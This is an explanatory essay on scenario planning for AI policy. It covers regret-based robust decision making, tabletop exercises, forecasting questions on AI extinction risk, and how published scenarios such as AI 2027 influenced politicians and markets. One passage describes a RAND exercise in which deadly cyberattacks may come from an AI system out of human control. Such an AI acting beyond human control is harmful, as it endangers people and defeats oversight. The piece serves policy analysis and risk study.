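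The office wants each department to ask what each scenario would mean for its own area, and to use the scenarios for contingency plans and early warning. It also admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider use. But laws or costs could keep most people from using very capable AI, and a policy that passed tests against all five of the office's scenarios could still fail in that case. Officials could borrow from other sets of scenarios to fill such gaps. For example, in one of the five scenarios in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, private money for huge training facilities runs out.

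Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict AI, so people should evaluate strategies under several scenarios. That is reasonable, but people still need a way to choose between policies when each does best in a different scenario.

RAND developed a method for that choice. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run each policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it. They often measure failure by regret, which is the loss compared with the best choice for that scenario:

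regret = best score that any policy gets in the scenario − this policy's score

Here are three policies in three of the British scenarios, with made-up scores out of 100 and the regret in brackets:

| Policy | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 (0) | 60 (15) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Strict licensing | 50 (40) | 65 (10) | 70 (0) | 40 |
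| Light rules that tighten after warning signs | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 55 (15) | 15 |

The adaptable policy is best in only one scenario, but it comes close to the best policy in the others. A government that wants to limit its largest regret would choose it, and would not need to assign probabilities to the scenarios to do so.

Probabilities can still change which policy scores better. If Transformation Economy has a 10% chance, permanently light rules have a higher average score than the adaptable policy only when Take-Off has less than about a 14% chance. Debating whether Take-Off's chance is above or below 14% is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

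Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a ban on advanced AI that scores 10, 20 and 100 in the three scenarios. Every other policy's regret in Take-Off then rises by 30. The adaptable policy's largest regret is now 45 and strict licensing's is still 40, so strict licensing becomes the choice, even though neither policy has changed and nobody wants the ban.

RAND has used the method on problems such as water supply in Southern California. Its researchers found that one agency's plan there would become very expensive if the climate grew drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and climate change cut imported supplies more than expected. They could calculate this because they had a reasonable model of rain, pipes and costs. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI law affects the chance of a takeover, so the scores in such a table would be opinions, and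 running thousands of scenarios wouldn't improve them.

### Rehearsing decisions

A tabletop exercise tests how people behave when opponents respond to a plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he wants AI policymakers to use these exercises as the armed forces do, and described how Japanese officers rehearsed their attack on Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese carriers and badly damaged them. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost four carriers. Players in the SIGMA games on Vietnam also found a weakness that their superiors ignored.

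The longest-running AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players have included officials, researchers, students and people from technology companies. Teams often ended up racing each other, and the international agreements they made were hard to maintain. Theft of AI systems mattered a lot, and good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

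The report relies on what the people who ran the games remembered, so it doesn't establish how often each outcome occurred. The designers also decided which technologies were possible and how dangerous they were. If the rules reward whoever develops a technology first, a race among the players results partly from those rules.

RAND has run exercises called Infinite Potential, in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, deadly cyberattacks hit Los Angeles, and the players don't know at first whether a foreign state or an AI system out of human control is responsible. Their response depended heavily on whom they blamed. Options that made sense against a foreign state, such as threatening to retaliate, were little use against software with no territory. The exercise is good evidence that officials need a way to quickly identify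 who or what is behind an attack. Like RAND's Baltic games, though, it doesn't indicate how likely such an attack is.

Some governments have held exercises of their own. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a day-long exercise that the Canadian think tank ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. Participants came from government, universities and business. In a day, officials could discover, for example, that nobody knows who could order a data centre to shut down. To find out whether the exercise had any effect, the organisers would have to check a year later whether anyone had fixed the problem.

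Turner and Kokotajlo value their exercise because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role, so the resulting story doesn't depend on people failing to act in their own interests. But the organisers assign those roles, and a player who has read that China's leader wants to win the race will probably race. The outcome then reflects the briefing as much as any insight into China. Players also know that nobody will die as a result of their choices. Those choices are more convincing when officials play their own jobs, and when different organisers with different rules get the same result.

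### Watching for change

*A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes connecting scenarios with forecasts. Scenario planners describe important futures but rarely say which one is coming, and the accurate probabilities that forecasters give are mostly for short-range questions that may not matter much. The article suggests working backwards from each scenario to questions about events that would happen earlier or more often if that future were approaching, then asking skilled forecasters to answer them.

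For the Open Frontier scenario, one forecasting question might be whether the best freely available model will be less than three months behind the best private one at the end of 2027. If the forecast rises from 20% to 60% during 2027, officials have a warning months before that date, whereas an ordinary signpost gives them no information until then. They need several related questions because any single event could happen for reasons unrelated to the scenario.

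Good questions are hard to find, since a question can be easy to settle and tell people almost nothing. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and considers two events that could happen by 2030:

| Event | Chance that it happens | Extinction risk if it does | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 4 points |
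| B | 50% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |

For event A, the average change is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 points, so learning whether A happened would be worth about eight times as much as learning whether B did.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tested a way of finding questions like A in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers asked 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters which events would greatly change their minds about the risk from AI. They arranged these events as trees, with each event leading to further questions and a new estimate of the risk. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their forecast of extinction by 2100. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting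 platforms.

The difference is large and probably not due to chance alone (p = 0.025). But the popular questions were easy to beat, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to learn about extinction. The result also depends on eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and they may not change them as predicted.

Another of the institute's studies, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), suggests that such questions may settle little. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. Officials who want events to settle the argument before they act may therefore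 have a long wait.

A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on its 1972 scenarios. In the table of regrets, the adaptable policy scores 55 in Take-Off only if the government tightens the rules. If the government does so only a third of the time, and the policy scores 10 otherwise, the average score falls to 25 and the regret rises to 45, which is worse than the largest regret for strict licensing. A government can make this tightening more likely by writing the stricter rules in advance and naming the forecast or event that will bring them into force.

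### Persuading the public

*AI 2027* reached more politicians than most policy papers do. Its readers include Vice President Vance, whom the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed in May 2025. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

Policymakers can read a scenario and still miss its point. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same reasoning leads to disaster in the race ending. One conversation can't show how the story affected his views, which he may have held already. But Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the team on *AI 2040*, has criticised the team's writing for reinforcing the idea of a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right. The team had adopted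 the framing because policymakers in Washington already thought that way.

A scenario can also affect people who don't believe it. On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as if in June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10% and the stock market has lost more than a third of its value. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction. American share prices fell about 1% the next day, and Bloomberg and other news organisations linked the scenario to larger falls in the shares of companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express.

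Investors were also reacting to news about tariffs that day, so the fall in the whole market is weak evidence of the story's influence. The falls in the named companies' share prices are better evidence, though a proper test would compare them with the share prices of similar companies that the story left out. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that investors expected the crisis, because someone who thinks the story is nonsense may still sell if they expect others to take it seriously.

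### What a writer owes the reader

Most people learn of a famous scenario through its title or a sentence in the news. Mowshowitz predicted that most people who discussed Plan A would never read it and would reduce it to a few points, such as slowing down and making a deal with China. People who don't read a scenario won't see a disclaimer in its notes. The writer should therefore state beside the title whether the story is a prediction, a possibility or a recommendation, along with the forecast dates and the probability. The writer should also disclose there whether they or their employer could make money from the public's reaction.

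Readers of the full text need to know which parts the writer wants, which the writer expects, and which are there to keep the story moving. Mowshowitz says that Ngo and many other readers had trouble telling these apart in Plan A. The team published a supplement on its assumptions partly to help, and said in its reply to Krier that it wished it had done better. Labels in the story itself would have been easier to find than a supplement.

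Ngo had also advised removing the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed, because critics would then have complained that the plan had no dates. Dates within the story make the story easier to check, but putting one in the title is harder to defend. Alexander explains that superintelligence follows so soon after people hand control to AI in 2040 "just for narrative flow". He adds that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them wait.
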